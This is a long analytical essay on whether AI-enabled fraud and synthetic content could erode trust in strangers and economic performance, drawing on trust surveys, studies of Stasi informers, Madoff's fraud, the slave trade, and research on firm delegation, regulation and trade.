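Losing money to a cloned voice gives a person a stronger reason to distrust strangers than watching a video in an experiment does. Silver and colleagues write that people learn to trust partly from how others have treated them, and that events such as losing a job or suffering discrimination can reduce trust. Fraud could plausibly do the same, through either the betrayal or the financial strain that follows. But these comparisons with other misfortunes don't show how much less a fraud victim trusts strangers afterwards.

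Whether a fraud lowers the victim's trust in strangers may depend on the kind of fraud. In a 2024 Hong Kong case that Ferrara describes, criminals faked a video meeting with an employee's senior colleagues and persuaded the employee to transfer large sums. The fraud worked because the employee trusted familiar faces. Such a victim might become warier of video calls, or of urgent requests from the boss, without thinking worse of people in general. Someone deceived by a fake seller or an invented romantic partner did trust a stranger, and so has more reason to distrust strangers in general.

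Comparing fraud victims with other people would not show whether fraud lowers trust. Silver and colleagues point out that people can be too trusting and fall for scams. If trusting people are defrauded more often, victims could look about as trusting as others even after the fraud had lowered their trust. Researchers would need to know how trusting the victims were beforehand. Pew questioned some Americans in both 2020 and 2025, but its analysis of them compared people by sex, age, race, education and finances, and did not include fraud.

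Even a strong effect on victims would have a limited direct effect on the trust share:

fall in trust share = share of adults defrauded × fall in trust among them

If AI-assisted fraud reached 5% of adults over ten years and made each of them 20 percentage points less likely to trust strangers, the share of adults who trust strangers would fall by 1 percentage point. The 5% and 20-point figures are invented. A much larger fall would require wariness to spread to people who were never defrauded, through relatives, news reports or warnings from banks.

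### Trust surveys before and after late 2022

If AI had already seriously damaged generalized trust, surveys might show it. The most worrying figures come from the General Social Survey. *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned essay from Well-Being in America based on the survey's data, reports that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 34% in 2018 to 26% in 2022 and 24.8% in 2024. The last two figures are the lowest since the series began in 1972.

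Most of that drop came too early for generative AI to explain. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so at most the last few weeks of that year's interviews could reflect it. Trust fell 1.2 points from 2022 to 2024. Well-Being in America puts the long-term decline at four to five points a decade, which would give a fall of almost 1 point over two years without AI. The difference between that and the measured fall is well within sampling error. Even if all 3,544 people interviewed in 2022 had answered the trust question, and the 2024 sample was just as large, the measured change could be wrong by about 2 points in either direction.

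The survey's methods changed too. NORC, which runs it, recommends telling readers that differences between the 2021 and 2022 results and earlier ones may come from new methods, real changes in opinion, or both. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of respondents answered online in 2021 and 46% in 2022. The 2024 survey also combined several methods (NORC, 2025).

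Interviewers used to record "it depends" as an answer to the trust question only if a respondent volunteered it. Online, NORC randomly chose which respondents saw this option and hid it from the rest. Far more people chose it when they could see it. Suppose 34% would trust and 66% would be careful, and then a fifth of each group switches to "it depends." The trusting answer falls to 27% of all replies, even though nobody's view of strangers has changed. Among people who still pick one of the two original answers, trust remains at 34%. Sparkman and colleagues advise caution when combining the two versions.

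However, answering online can't fully explain the low figures. In 2023–24, Pew Research Center asked 36,908 Americans the same question and found a trust share of 34%, with a margin of error of 0.8 points. Most also answered online, and nearly all the rest answered on paper. Two respected surveys taken at about the same time therefore differ by 8 or 9 points. This gap is much larger than any effect AI could plausibly have had in its first two years. Until someone explains it, neither survey's level is a safe baseline.

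Changes within a single survey are easier to interpret. Pew's figures in the table come from other versions of the question, so only their changes can be compared, roughly, with those in the General Social Survey.

| Survey | Period | Change in share who trust most people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Social Survey, United States | 2018 to 2022 | −8 points |
| General Social Survey, United States | 2022 to 2024 | −1 point |
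| Pew Research Center, United States | 2018 to 2025 | +3 points |
| Pew Research Center, the same 4,451 Americans | 2020 to 2025 | +3 points |
| Pew Research Center, Germany | 2020 to 2025 | +13 points |
| Pew Research Center, Sweden | 2020 to 2025 | +12 points |
| Pew Research Center, France | 2020 to 2025 | −6 points |
| Pew Research Center, Indonesia | 2024 to 2025 | +12 points |

In the United States, Pew found no decline in trust with any of three versions of the question. Among the people it surveyed twice, 73% gave the same answer both times, 14% gained trust and 11% lost it. This is better evidence than a comparison of two separate samples, because a change in who responded can't explain the result.

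Results from other countries vary far more than AI could easily explain. Germans, Swedes and the French all got access to the same tools at about the same time, yet trust rose sharply in two of these countries and fell in the third. The pandemic is another possible explanation. Pew did its earlier survey in the pandemic's first months, when strangers could be a health risk, and trust might have risen as that fear faded. Indonesia's gain of 12 points in a single year is a reason to be cautious about the data, because real trust rarely changes so fast.

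The two large international surveys add little evidence about AI's effect on trust. Silver and colleagues report that in the World Values Survey, trust has risen by about 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The European Social Survey, which uses a scale from 0 to 10, also shows trust rising in many European countries. Most of those two decades came before generative AI reached the public. Still, the increases show that trust can grow while people spend more of their lives online, which counts against the idea that digital technology must erode it.

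The long decline in Americans' trust also has explanations unrelated to AI, and those causes would continue with or without it. Each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 26% of adults under 30 trusted most people, compared with 44% of those aged 65 or older, so the national figure tends to fall as older people die. Silver and colleagues also mention political hostility, inequality, fewer shared news sources and more time spent alone. In a 2019 Pew survey, well before ChatGPT, 54% of Americans said that made-up news had a big impact on people's confidence in each other.

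AI could be lowering trust even if surveys show it flat or rising. If recovery from the pandemic added 3 points to American trust and AI took away 2, surveys would show a gain of 1. Ordinary polls would also miss a small loss. Pew's recent national surveys have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the change between two of them can be off by about 2 points from sampling error alone. A better test would follow the same people for several years and compare those who often see synthetic content with those who rarely do. It would have to account for how much they trusted strangers at the start, because people who already distrust strangers may be quicker to think that what they see is fake.

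## Whether a fall in trust within a lifetime harms an economy

Most regressions on trust and growth compare countries that have long differed in trust. A country with generations of high trust may have built up advantages that a recent loss of trust would not remove. Events outside the economy that lowered trust more in some places than in others, such as the work of a secret police force or a huge fraud, are a better guide to what AI might do. But such events can also make people poorer directly, through fear, emigration or lost wealth.

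### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, relied on informers, ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 informers, nearly 1% of the population, as well as 85,000 regular employees. People could lose a promotion or a place at university because of a bad report, and their relatives often got into trouble too. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether people from the most heavily watched places trusted less and earned less after Germany reunified in 1990.

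The share of residents who actively spied for the Stasi averaged 0.38% and ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. Simply comparing these counties is misleading because the Stasi did not place informers at random. In the working-paper version of their study, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) report that people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, possibly because the Stasi placed more informers where people were already sociable and prosperous.

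To get around this, Lichter and colleagues compared only neighboring East German counties on opposite sides of a district border. These counties had the same laws, because the government in Berlin made almost all political decisions and the 15 districts had no power to pass laws. But they often had quite different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others.

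Even neighboring counties can differ in ways that attract informers; one might have had an active group of dissidents, for example. So the researchers used an instrumental variable, the average share of informers in the *other* counties of the same district. Suppose a county's share is 0.6% because of its dissidents. The rest of its district averages 0.5%, and the rest of the district across the border averages 0.3%. The analysis uses the gap between 0.5% and 0.3%, which reflects the two district offices' habits and leaves out the extra informers whom the dissidents attracted.

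This method works if the district offices affected people only through surveillance. The offices differed in more than their use of informers. Magdeburg had 8% of the population but 17% of the bugged telephone conversations, so the estimates may include the effects of other kinds of spying. Lichter and colleagues checked the same pairs of counties in the 1920s and 1930s and found no significant differences in religion, voting, unemployment or self-employment, but with only 102 observations they could have missed moderate differences.

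The data come from a long-running survey that first included East Germans in June 1990. Lichter and colleagues classified people by where they had lived in 1989 and followed them until 2010, even if they moved. The table shows the estimated effect of an increase of one standard deviation in informers per resident, or about one more informer for every 700 residents.

| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
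| --- | --- |
| Trust in strangers | −0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | −€84, or about 5% |
| Share of time unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | −1.6 percentage points |
| Education | −0.28 years |

The self-employment result is the weakest of these, because it narrowly loses statistical significance under two alternative tests.

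The survey did not use the standard trust question, but its results can be roughly converted. In a country with a trust share of 34%, a tenth of a standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. If the informers had reduced income only by reducing trust, each percentage point of trust lost would have lowered income by a little over 1%, which is about what a trust coefficient of 0.06 would produce over twenty years. This income effect is better treated as an upper limit, since informers could also have reduced income in other ways.

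### Distrust or the secret police?

Emigration is one of those other ways. According to the research institute IZA's summary of the study's first version, heavily watched counties lost more of their population after 1989. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), a later draft, still listed emigration among the effects. The 2019 version follows individuals and finds that people from heavily watched counties were not significantly more likely to leave. Adjusting for changes in county population also doesn't alter the other results, so emigration is probably not the main explanation.

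Punishment is harder to rule out as an explanation. The results barely change when Lichter and colleagues adjust for political arrests, but the Stasi preferred quieter methods, such as keeping suspects out of university. An extra year of schooling raises income by about 10%, so losing 0.28 years accounts for roughly half of the estimated loss of income. If the regime simply barred people from studying, a fall in trust did not cause that half.

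Lichter and colleagues argue that distrust played a large part. People aged 16 to 29 in 1989 could still have gone to university after the regime fell, so bans on studying should have harmed them least. But they lost the most education, about 0.41 years, compared with 0.20 for people born before 1945. However, the figures on informers come from 1980–88, when people in the older group were at least 35 and had usually finished studying, so bans during those years would also have hurt the younger group most.

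The researchers also tested the role of trust directly. Using only people who had answered all the relevant questions, they adjusted for trust in strangers, reciprocal behavior, intention to vote, political interest and political engagement. If informers reduced income by changing these attitudes and habits, the estimated income loss should shrink after the adjustment.

| Effect of one standard deviation more informers | Before adjusting | After adjusting |
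| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of education | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Share of time unemployed | +1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Income of people in work | −5.7% | −4.2% |

Most of the effect on education and unemployment disappears, but only about a quarter of the effect on income does. Survey answers measure attitudes imprecisely, so the test probably understates how much attitudes matter. But three of the five measures concern politics, and poor education could make people less trusting. Lichter and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

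They also point out that the social damage came first. People from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics from 1990 onwards, but their incomes fell behind only in the mid-1990s. We would expect that order if the social damage caused the economic damage. However, the survey did not ask about trust in strangers until 2003, so nobody knows whether that trust fell before incomes did.

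The harm lasted two decades but seems to be fading. Most of the effects are smaller among people born after 1973, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime. The study is good evidence that surveillance damaged both trust and incomes within a lifetime, but it does not show how much of the lost income was due to distrust.

### How Madoff's fraud affected people he never cheated

AI-assisted fraud could lower national trust much further if people who were never cheated also became wary. The American financier Bernard Madoff's fraud shows how such people can react. His Ponzi scheme, which paid existing investors with money from new ones, collapsed in December 2008. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) identified about 10,000 names and their addresses from a client list that a court published.

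They compared investment advisers, firms that invest their clients' money, before and after the collapse. An adviser whose clients' states had one standard deviation more Madoff victims per person lost about 4.9% of the assets it managed, beyond any changes that affected advisers generally. Such advisers were also about 44% more likely to close in 2009 or 2010, though few advisers closed (2.7% on average).

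These withdrawals total about $363 billion. Gurun and colleagues estimate that banks in neighborhoods with victims took in about $97 billion more in deposits, which are safe but earn little. They cannot say where the rest of the money went.

Lost wealth explains little of the $363 billion in withdrawals. The losses of Madoff's victims could account for less than 5% of it, and the researchers excluded advisers who had invested with him. Most of the money must therefore have belonged to people he had not cheated.

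The financial crisis is a more serious rival explanation because it was at its worst in the same months. Madoff's clients were often older and richer than average, and such people might have become cautious in any crisis. But the results hold when Gurun and colleagues compare areas with similar ages and wealth, and when they adjust for house prices. Areas with more victims also did not show this pattern of withdrawals in other years between 2002 and 2012. The link with Madoff is convincing, although the $363 billion total depends on applying an average effect to thousands of very different firms.

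Wariness appears to have spread through personal contact. Madoff had found many of his clients in the Jewish community, and withdrawals were larger in areas with both more victims and a larger Jewish population. Bank deposits grew by about an extra 5% in a victim's own postal area and almost an extra 3% within ten miles, with no extra growth farther away. News coverage may also have frightened people everywhere, but an effect shared by all areas would not show up in a comparison between them.

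There was no sign that the money returned within four years. In the German newspaper experiment, by contrast, researchers found no lasting effect on trust in news a year after a quiz about AI images. Having a neighbor who was ruined seems to affect people for longer than taking a quiz.

It is less clear that the fraud reduced total output. Savers who moved money from shares to the bank missed the recovery of 2009, when American shares returned 28%, but the buyers of those shares received that gain. The banks could also lend the new deposits. The economy would have lost only if risky businesses received less money overall, as savers' behavior in Zak and Knack's model implies. Gurun and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

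Using data from Gallup polls, Gurun and colleagues also found that the people most exposed to the fraud lost more confidence in the criminal justice system, but their study has no figures on trust in strangers. Advisers who also helped clients plan their finances, and so knew them better, avoided about three quarters of the withdrawals associated with Madoff's victims. Some investors evidently stopped trusting the industry but still trusted an adviser they knew.

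### Mistrust that outlived the slave trade

Mistrust may last far longer than four years. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) studied the effects of a trade that lasted more than 400 years. Traders shipped about 12.7 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic and 1.1 million across the Indian Ocean, according to Nunn's *Empirical Evidence on the Long-Term Impacts of Africa's Slave Trades* (2011).

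At first, most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people began to protect themselves by capturing others and exchanging them for guns. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and relatives or supposed friends had sold almost 20%. Parents living with these dangers had good reason to teach their children to be suspicious.

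Nunn and Wantchekon combined slave-ship records with a 2005 survey of Africans. About a century after the slave trade ended, people whose ethnic groups had lost more members to it had less trust in their relatives, neighbors, other members of their group and local government. Traders may have found it easier to obtain captives from groups that were already distrustful. To address this, the researchers used a group's distance from the coast as an instrument for how many people it lost, since traders took fewer people from inland groups. Distance from the coast does not predict trust in Asia or Europe, which suggests that living near the sea does not itself make people distrustful.

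They also asked whether descendants distrust others out of habit or because the trade left behind weak courts and dishonest neighbors. People who have moved help answer this, because their surroundings have changed but their upbringing hasn't. The history of a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they now live. This is some of the best evidence that families can pass on mistrust after its cause has gone.

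Later work makes the finding less certain, although Deconinck and Verpoorten (2012), in *Narrow and scientific replication*, confirmed it with 2008 survey data that covered two more countries. Zanella (2025), in a replication also titled *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, reproduced the original results with the original survey but failed to replicate some of the central findings with more recent ones. Berggreen-Clausen and Gokmen find that the effect comes mostly from areas suited to the disease-carrying tsetse fly and from groups near the old trade route across the Sahara. If so, the effect may depend on local conditions that few other places share.

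Studies of this kind also face a statistical problem. Neighboring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, so any two maps with a strong regional pattern can appear related. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) warns that many studies of distant history may have mistaken such coincidences for lasting effects.

The slave trade could have made Africa poorer without any loss of trust. It removed millions of people, many of them young, and weakened governments and courts. In a 2008 study, Nunn found that the countries that lost the most people are poorer today, but he could not establish why. His work with Wantchekon shows that mistrust is a possible reason, but not how much of today's poverty it explains.

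### Greece and Denmark

The largest recent changes in trust among rich countries had causes other than secret police or slave traders. In Roth's data, the trust share fell continuously in Greece, by 39.7 percentage points between 1985 and 2015, and rose by 22 points in Denmark between 1980 and 2015. If trust strongly affects growth, the effect should be visible in these two countries.

Greece's debt crisis could have caused both its depression and its fall in trust. With a coefficient of 0.06, losing 39.7 points of trust would slow growth by 2.4 percentage points a year, which seems consistent with the Greek economy shrinking by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013. But the crisis could itself have lowered trust, through unemployment and pension cuts or by exposing the government's failures. In 2009 Greeks learned that their government had badly understated its deficit, which gave citizens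 a reason to lose trust and lenders a reason to stop lending.

In the early 2000s, before the crisis, trust was already falling in Greece even though the economy was growing quickly. The figures are consistent with distrust doing damage that cheap foreign loans hid, but also with distrust having little effect on growth.

Denmark's case is also hard to interpret. By the same coefficient, its rise in trust should have raised annual growth by 1.3 percentage points, but growth was slower after 2000 than in the two decades before. Roth's curve predicts a slowdown at Danish levels of trust, though growth slowed in most rich countries, including some where trust did not rise. Danes may also have become more trusting because they were prosperous and had honest officials.

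Both cases lack a comparison. An East German county could be compared with a neighbor that had the same laws and fewer informers, but no country otherwise like Greece had the debt crisis without the loss of trust. Roth's five-yearly figures are also too sparse to show whether trust or the economy changed first.

### How synthetic content differs from these shocks

The three shocks differ from synthetic content, and from one another, in ways that affect how far their results apply to AI.

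| | Source | Was the betrayer someone the victim knew? | Intensity | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stasi informers | The state, through ordinary citizens | Usually | Nearly 1% of people informed on others, and careers were at risk | About 40 years |
| Madoff's fraud | One financier | Sometimes, often through a shared community | About 10,000 named investors, of whom perhaps half lost money | A single revelation |
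| Slave trade | Raiders, merchants, neighbors and relatives | Sometimes | About 14 million people shipped across two oceans | More than 400 years |
| Synthetic content | Criminals, companies and anonymous users | Rarely, but a fake may imitate someone the victim knows | Very many people see it, and few suffer a serious loss | A few years so far, with no end in sight |

The main reason to expect less damage from AI is that sometimes encountering fake videos would probably lower trust by much less than living among Stasi informers did. If the East German results hold across the whole range, removing all the informers from an average county would have raised trust in strangers by about 0.28 standard deviations, or roughly 13 points of trust share. The Stasi's full effect may have been larger, because a comparison of counties misses any fear that all East Germans felt equally. Even so, that effect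 took four decades of friends betraying friends, with the state's power behind them.

The damage to trust also depends on who the betrayer is. An East German could not protect himself by meeting a friend in person, because the friend might be the informer. Someone who receives a strange call in her brother's voice can hang up and call him back. If the call was fake, she has reason to trust phone calls less, but not her brother. Similarly, Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to do less harm than informers to trust within people's social circles, though it could still damage trust in institutions.

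The same difference could make AI worse for *generalized* trust. A Stasi informer's victim had reason to doubt his friends and might have extended that doubt to strangers. The victim of a fake seller has a direct reason to doubt strangers, and she may respond by dealing only with familiar people and firms, like the investors who stayed with advisers they knew.

Both the Stasi and the slave trade also rewarded people for betraying others, so people had good reason to become suspicious. Nunn and Wantchekon found that other Africans have less trust in the groups that lost the most people to slavery, which suggests that the trade may have made people less trustworthy as well as less trusting. AI makes cheating easier for criminals, but it gives most people no new reason to cheat a neighbor. As long as most people stay honest, those who trust a stranger will usually find their trust justified,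 which should help trust recover.

How quickly trust might recover is uncertain. Nunn and Wantchekon cite research by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln on a different attitude, East Germans' support for government intervention in the economy. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the difference between East and West Germans after 45 years of division would take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. If trust recovered at a similar rate, the effects of a few years of AI fraud would last only a few years more. But East Germans' views began to change only after the regime ended, and synthetic content is likely to stay.

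## Whether lower trust makes firms smaller and institutions worse

Lower trust could make a country poorer in several ways. Chief executives might delegate fewer decisions, which would keep firms small. Importers might avoid unfamiliar suppliers, or courts and officials might get worse. Synthetic content probably can't affect all of these equally, because colleagues, unlike strangers online, usually know one another.

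### Why trust lets a firm grow

*The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) models a firm whose chief executive has limited time. Each of her plants has one manager and runs into problems, such as whether to replace a machine. The firm trains managers to solve the common problems, and they refer the rare ones to her.

Delegation is risky because a manager may make the wrong choice on purpose. He might buy an overpriced machine from a seller who bribed him. Trust, in this model, is the share of delegated problems that the chief executive expects a manager to handle correctly:

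expected output per plant = 1 − share delegated × (1 − trust)

Here, a plant that solves every problem correctly has an output of 1. If a manager handles 80% of the problems and his boss solves the rest correctly, she expects an output of 0.96 when she expects him to get 95% of his right.

She handles the remaining problems, and her time limits how many plants she can run:

number of plants = 1 ÷ (share of problems referred to her × time each takes)

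Suppose the head of a firm has one unit of time, each plant produces one problem, and each problem referred to her takes 0.1 units. If managers refer 20% of problems, she can run 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 50 plants. If distrust leads her to take back some decisions, so that managers refer 25%, she can run only 40.

Delegating another kind of problem gives her time to run more plants, but she has to train every manager to solve it and accept some bad decisions. When she trusts managers less, she expects more bad decisions, so she delegates less and the firm shrinks.

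If a manager's firm shrinks from 50 plants to 40, total output falls by less than a fifth, because someone else can run the other ten. Suppose each plant produces 1.1 units under her and 1 unit under her replacement. All 50 plants produce 55 units under her. With 40 under her and 10 under her replacement, they produce 54, a loss of about 2%. The loss would be larger if she were a much better manager than her replacement.

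Bloom and colleagues think such losses matter because growth depends heavily on good firms taking business from bad ones. They cite research that attributes about half of productivity growth in American manufacturing to this process. They also recognize that lower wages would offset part of the loss. Shrinking firms need fewer workers, so wages fall, and cheaper labor encourages firms to grow again, though not to their original size.

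### What plant managers said

In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and 11 countries in Europe and Asia. Most of the firms had between 100 and 5,000 workers. The interviewers asked how much a manager could spend on equipment without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales.

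The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers. A manager who needed approval to hire someone scored 4 out of 5 if headquarters had never refused, and 3 if headquarters approved about 80% of the time. Bloom and colleagues averaged the four answers into an index of delegation and compared it with the trust share in the region where the firm had its headquarters. Managers had the most freedom in Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and much less in Greece and Asia.

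The table shows how much more firms delegated where the trust share was 12 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation across regions.

| Firms compared | Difference in delegation |
| --- | --- |
| All firms, no adjustments | 0.15 standard deviations |
| All firms, adjusted | 0.07 standard deviations |
| Chief executive at a different site, adjusted | 0.11 standard deviations |
| Chief executive at the same site, adjusted | 0.03 standard deviations (not significant) |

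The adjusted figures come from comparing firms in the same country and industry with similar numbers of workers and similar shares of graduates. A difference of 0.07 standard deviations would move a typical firm from the 50th percentile of delegation to about the 53rd. This estimate may be too low, because trust could itself make firms larger, and comparing firms of equal size leaves out that part of its effect. The estimate hardly changed when Bloom and colleagues also adjusted for the quality of management, performance pay, family ownership and competition.

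The last two rows of the table fit the theory that trust matters more when the chief executive can't watch the manager work. But both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Trust also doesn't explain most of the variation in how much firms delegate. *The organization of firms across countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2009), an earlier version of the study, reports that cultural, legal and economic factors together account for four fifths of the variation between countries. But only about 15% of the variation among firms is between countries. Most of it is between firms in the same country and industry, which have similar levels of trust.

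### Trust in a foreign plant's managers

A trusting region may have other features that encourage delegation. To separate their effects from those of trust, Bloom and colleagues studied foreign-owned plants. A Swedish company and a French company with plants in California face the same local laws and hire from the same workforce. If the Swedish company gives its plant manager more freedom, local conditions can't be the reason. Bloom and colleagues found more delegation in plants whose parent companies came from more trusting countries.

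They then used a European survey that asked people how much they trusted the citizens of each other country. For 422 plants, they compared trust between the two countries with how much the parent company delegated, adjusting for all fixed characteristics of the parent's country and the plant's. Companies delegated more to plants in countries whose citizens were more trusted in the company's home country. A French company would typically give a manager in Belgium more freedom than one in Britain. This is the best evidence in the study, because a general French tendency to centralize decisions can't explain the difference between the two managers.

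However, the trust share of the parent company's country no longer predicted delegation once Bloom and colleagues controlled for this specific trust. Delegation seems to depend on how much headquarters trusts the people who run the plant. If so, a fall in trust in strangers would reduce delegation only if bosses also trusted their own managers less.

Companies that delegate successfully in a country might also come to trust its people. To guard against this, Bloom and colleagues used the similarity of two countries' religions as an instrument for trust, and the estimated effect almost doubled. The measure comes from *Cultural Biases in Economic Exchange?* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2008), which used it with a measure of shared ethnic origin to study trade. The estimates in that study also became much larger, and Guiso and colleagues concluded that culture probably affects trade in other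 ways besides trust. The same could be true of delegation, since a shared religion may come with shared customs that make a foreign manager easier to understand, whether or not anyone trusts him more.

### Larger firms in more trusting places

Before this model, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues argued in *Trust in Large Organizations* (1997) that trust should matter most in large organizations. In a small workshop, the same people deal with one another every day, so a cheat soon loses everyone's cooperation. In a large company, employees often have to cooperate with someone they may not work with again. Comparing countries, they found that the combined size of each country's 25 largest listed companies was greater where people were more trusting.

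*From Governments to Business, Trust is Key to Success* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that La Porta and colleagues linked trust to more efficient courts and to infant mortality. This breadth is a reason for caution, because a measure that predicts both company size and infant survival may partly reflect how well a country is run.

Bloom and colleagues compared 110 regions, adjusting for country. Where the trust share was 12 points higher, the average firm had about 30% more employees. By this estimate, a firm would be a fifth smaller where the trust share was about 10 points lower. Trust ranged from 13% in Assam, India, to 76% in Norrland, Sweden. Bloom and colleagues equate this gap with a tripling of firm size, although their formula implies firms more than four times as large.

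These figures probably overstate the effect of trust. The comparison accounts for country but not for other differences between regions, such as wealth or industry. It also seems unlikely that a 12-point increase in trust makes firms 30% larger mainly through delegation, since the same increase is associated with only slightly more delegation.

Bloom and colleagues did not measure how much output a country loses when its firms stay small. They also see a region's trust as mostly a product of its distant past, so a firm that grew large in a trusting region might not sell a fifth of its plants if trust fell by 10 points.

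### How distrust can produce bad rules

A loss of trust could also harm an economy through politics. Aghion, Algan and colleagues argue in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that people in countries with corrupt governments often want more government control because they trust private business even less than they trust officials.

In the model, families raise children to be either civic or uncivic. Uncivic people who start businesses harm everyone else by polluting, selling dangerous goods or cheating, while civic people who start businesses do not. Voters decide whether people need an official's permission to start a business, but the officials come from the same population as everyone else.

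Officials can't tell which applicants are civic, so a civic official refuses everyone to be safe, while an uncivic one sells permission for a bribe. Civic applicants won't pay, so only uncivic people who can afford the bribe open businesses.

Leaving out a small bonus that Aghion and colleagues give civic entrepreneurs, the benefit to society per person is

without regulation = 0.5 − share uncivic × harm

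with regulation = −0.5 × (share uncivic)² × (harm − 0.75)

Zero stands for a society where nobody starts a business. The harm is the loss one uncivic business causes everyone else, and it is always greater than 1, the most any business can produce. The table uses a harm of 1.5.

| Share of people who are civic | Benefit without regulation | Benefit with regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.35 | about 0 |
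| 60% | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |

When 90% of people are civic, regulation would destroy a lot of honest business to stop a little harm, so voters reject it. When fewer than about 63% are civic, voters prefer regulation, even though they know some officials take bribes, because even a corrupt system keeps out most harmful businesses.

Under regulation, civic people can neither open businesses nor profit from bribes, so parents have less reason to raise civic children. As the number of uncivic people grows, voters have even more reason to want regulation. A society can therefore settle into a stable state with either civic people and few rules or uncivic people and many rules.

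Voters in this model know exactly how many people are civic. If AI fraud made them underestimate that number, the model suggests the damage could last. Suppose 70% of people are civic, but a wave of scams convinces voters that only 60% are. They will vote for regulation their society does not need, and the regulation will reward dishonesty until their low opinion becomes accurate. Aghion and colleagues did not study mistakes of this kind.

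Aghion and colleagues have fairly good evidence for the first half of their argument, that distrust leads people to want regulation. Across 57 countries, differences in distrust account for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. Distrust is less closely related to employment rules, and among poor countries it has no clear relationship with regulation. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the pattern is obscured by some formerly communist countries, which had recently removed many controls and had not yet settled into either high trust with light regulation or low trust with heavy regulation.

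They also compared people within the same country. Those who distrusted others were more likely to think that competition is harmful and that the government should take more responsibility, but the differences were only 0.10 and 0.16 points on scales from 1 to 10. In formerly communist countries, distrustful people were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one. If the share of people who trust others fell by several percentage points, a country's average opinion about regulation would therefore change very little, unless the fall also changed what politicians offered.

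The evidence that regulation affects trust is weaker. Aghion and colleagues tested this using the end of communism, when governments with distrustful citizens suddenly allowed private business. Their model predicts that corruption would then rise and trust would fall. Between the surveys of about 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 points more in formerly communist countries than in the mostly rich members of the OECD. Distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 points more. Distrust of other people, which is what matters here, rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that is not statistically significant.

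Even a clear result would have shown only what happened when controls disappeared during an economic collapse, not that adding rules makes people less trusting. Wahl (2012) tested the theory with much older differences in trust and law, and found that the effect of a legal tradition brought from abroad depended on how trusting people already were. This supports the idea that trust shapes how well laws work, but the evidence concerns effects over centuries.

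### Trade between countries that trust each other

Guiso and colleagues studied whether people buy more from countries they trust. They used surveys in which about 1,000 people in each European country rated their trust in other nations from 1 (none at all) to 4 (a lot). Some of the differences in ratings have little to do with how honest a nation actually is. The British trusted the French less than they trusted Italians, but other Europeans did not. Guiso and colleagues connect such attitudes to differences in religion and appearance and to past wars, including a total of 198 years of war between France and England.

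The study adjusted for how trusting and how trusted each country was in general, as well as for distance, language and transport costs. When an importing country's trust in an exporting country was one standard deviation higher, exports were 10% higher. The effect was stronger for goods whose quality varies a lot, as one would expect if trust is the reason. Buyers of machinery, for example, have to rely on the seller more than buyers of standard steel do. Countries also invested more in places whose people they trusted.

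To check what the survey measured, Guiso and colleagues asked 1,990 people how likely a stranger was to return €1,000 he had received by mistake. Those who expected the money back also reported more trust, so the survey's trust answers seem to reflect beliefs about how honest a random person is.

Guiso and colleagues removed the effect of each country's general level of trust, so their 10% describes how buyers choose between foreign partners. It cannot be used to estimate how much trade would shrink if people trusted everyone less. British buyers who distrust French suppliers may buy the same goods from Germany, but if they came to distrust all foreign suppliers equally, they could switch only to suppliers at home. Trade might then fall by more or less than 10%, and the study doesn't show which.

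### Does trust work through courts and schools?

Trust might make businesses more productive directly, by saving them the cost of checking one another. It might also do so indirectly, by giving a country better courts and schools. Bjørnskov and Méon (2015), in *The productivity of trust*, tried to tell these apart using total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its capital, workers and schooling don't explain:

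productivity = output per worker ÷ (capital per worker^0.4 × human capital per worker^0.6)

In 2000, productivity averaged 75% of the American level in the more trusting half of countries and 56% in the less trusting half. Productivity here is output per worker after adjusting for capital and human capital, which is workers' skills estimated from their years of schooling. If two countries have equal capital and schooling, but a worker produces $80,000 a year in one and $60,000 in the other, productivity in the second is 75% of that in the first.

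When Bjørnskov and Méon adjusted for the quality of the legal system, the direct effect of trust on productivity fell to about zero. Adjusting for democracy made no difference. They conclude that trust raises productivity because it leads to better courts and more secure property. Trusting citizens may demand more of officials and agree on reforms more easily, and their officials are likely to be more honest in the first place.

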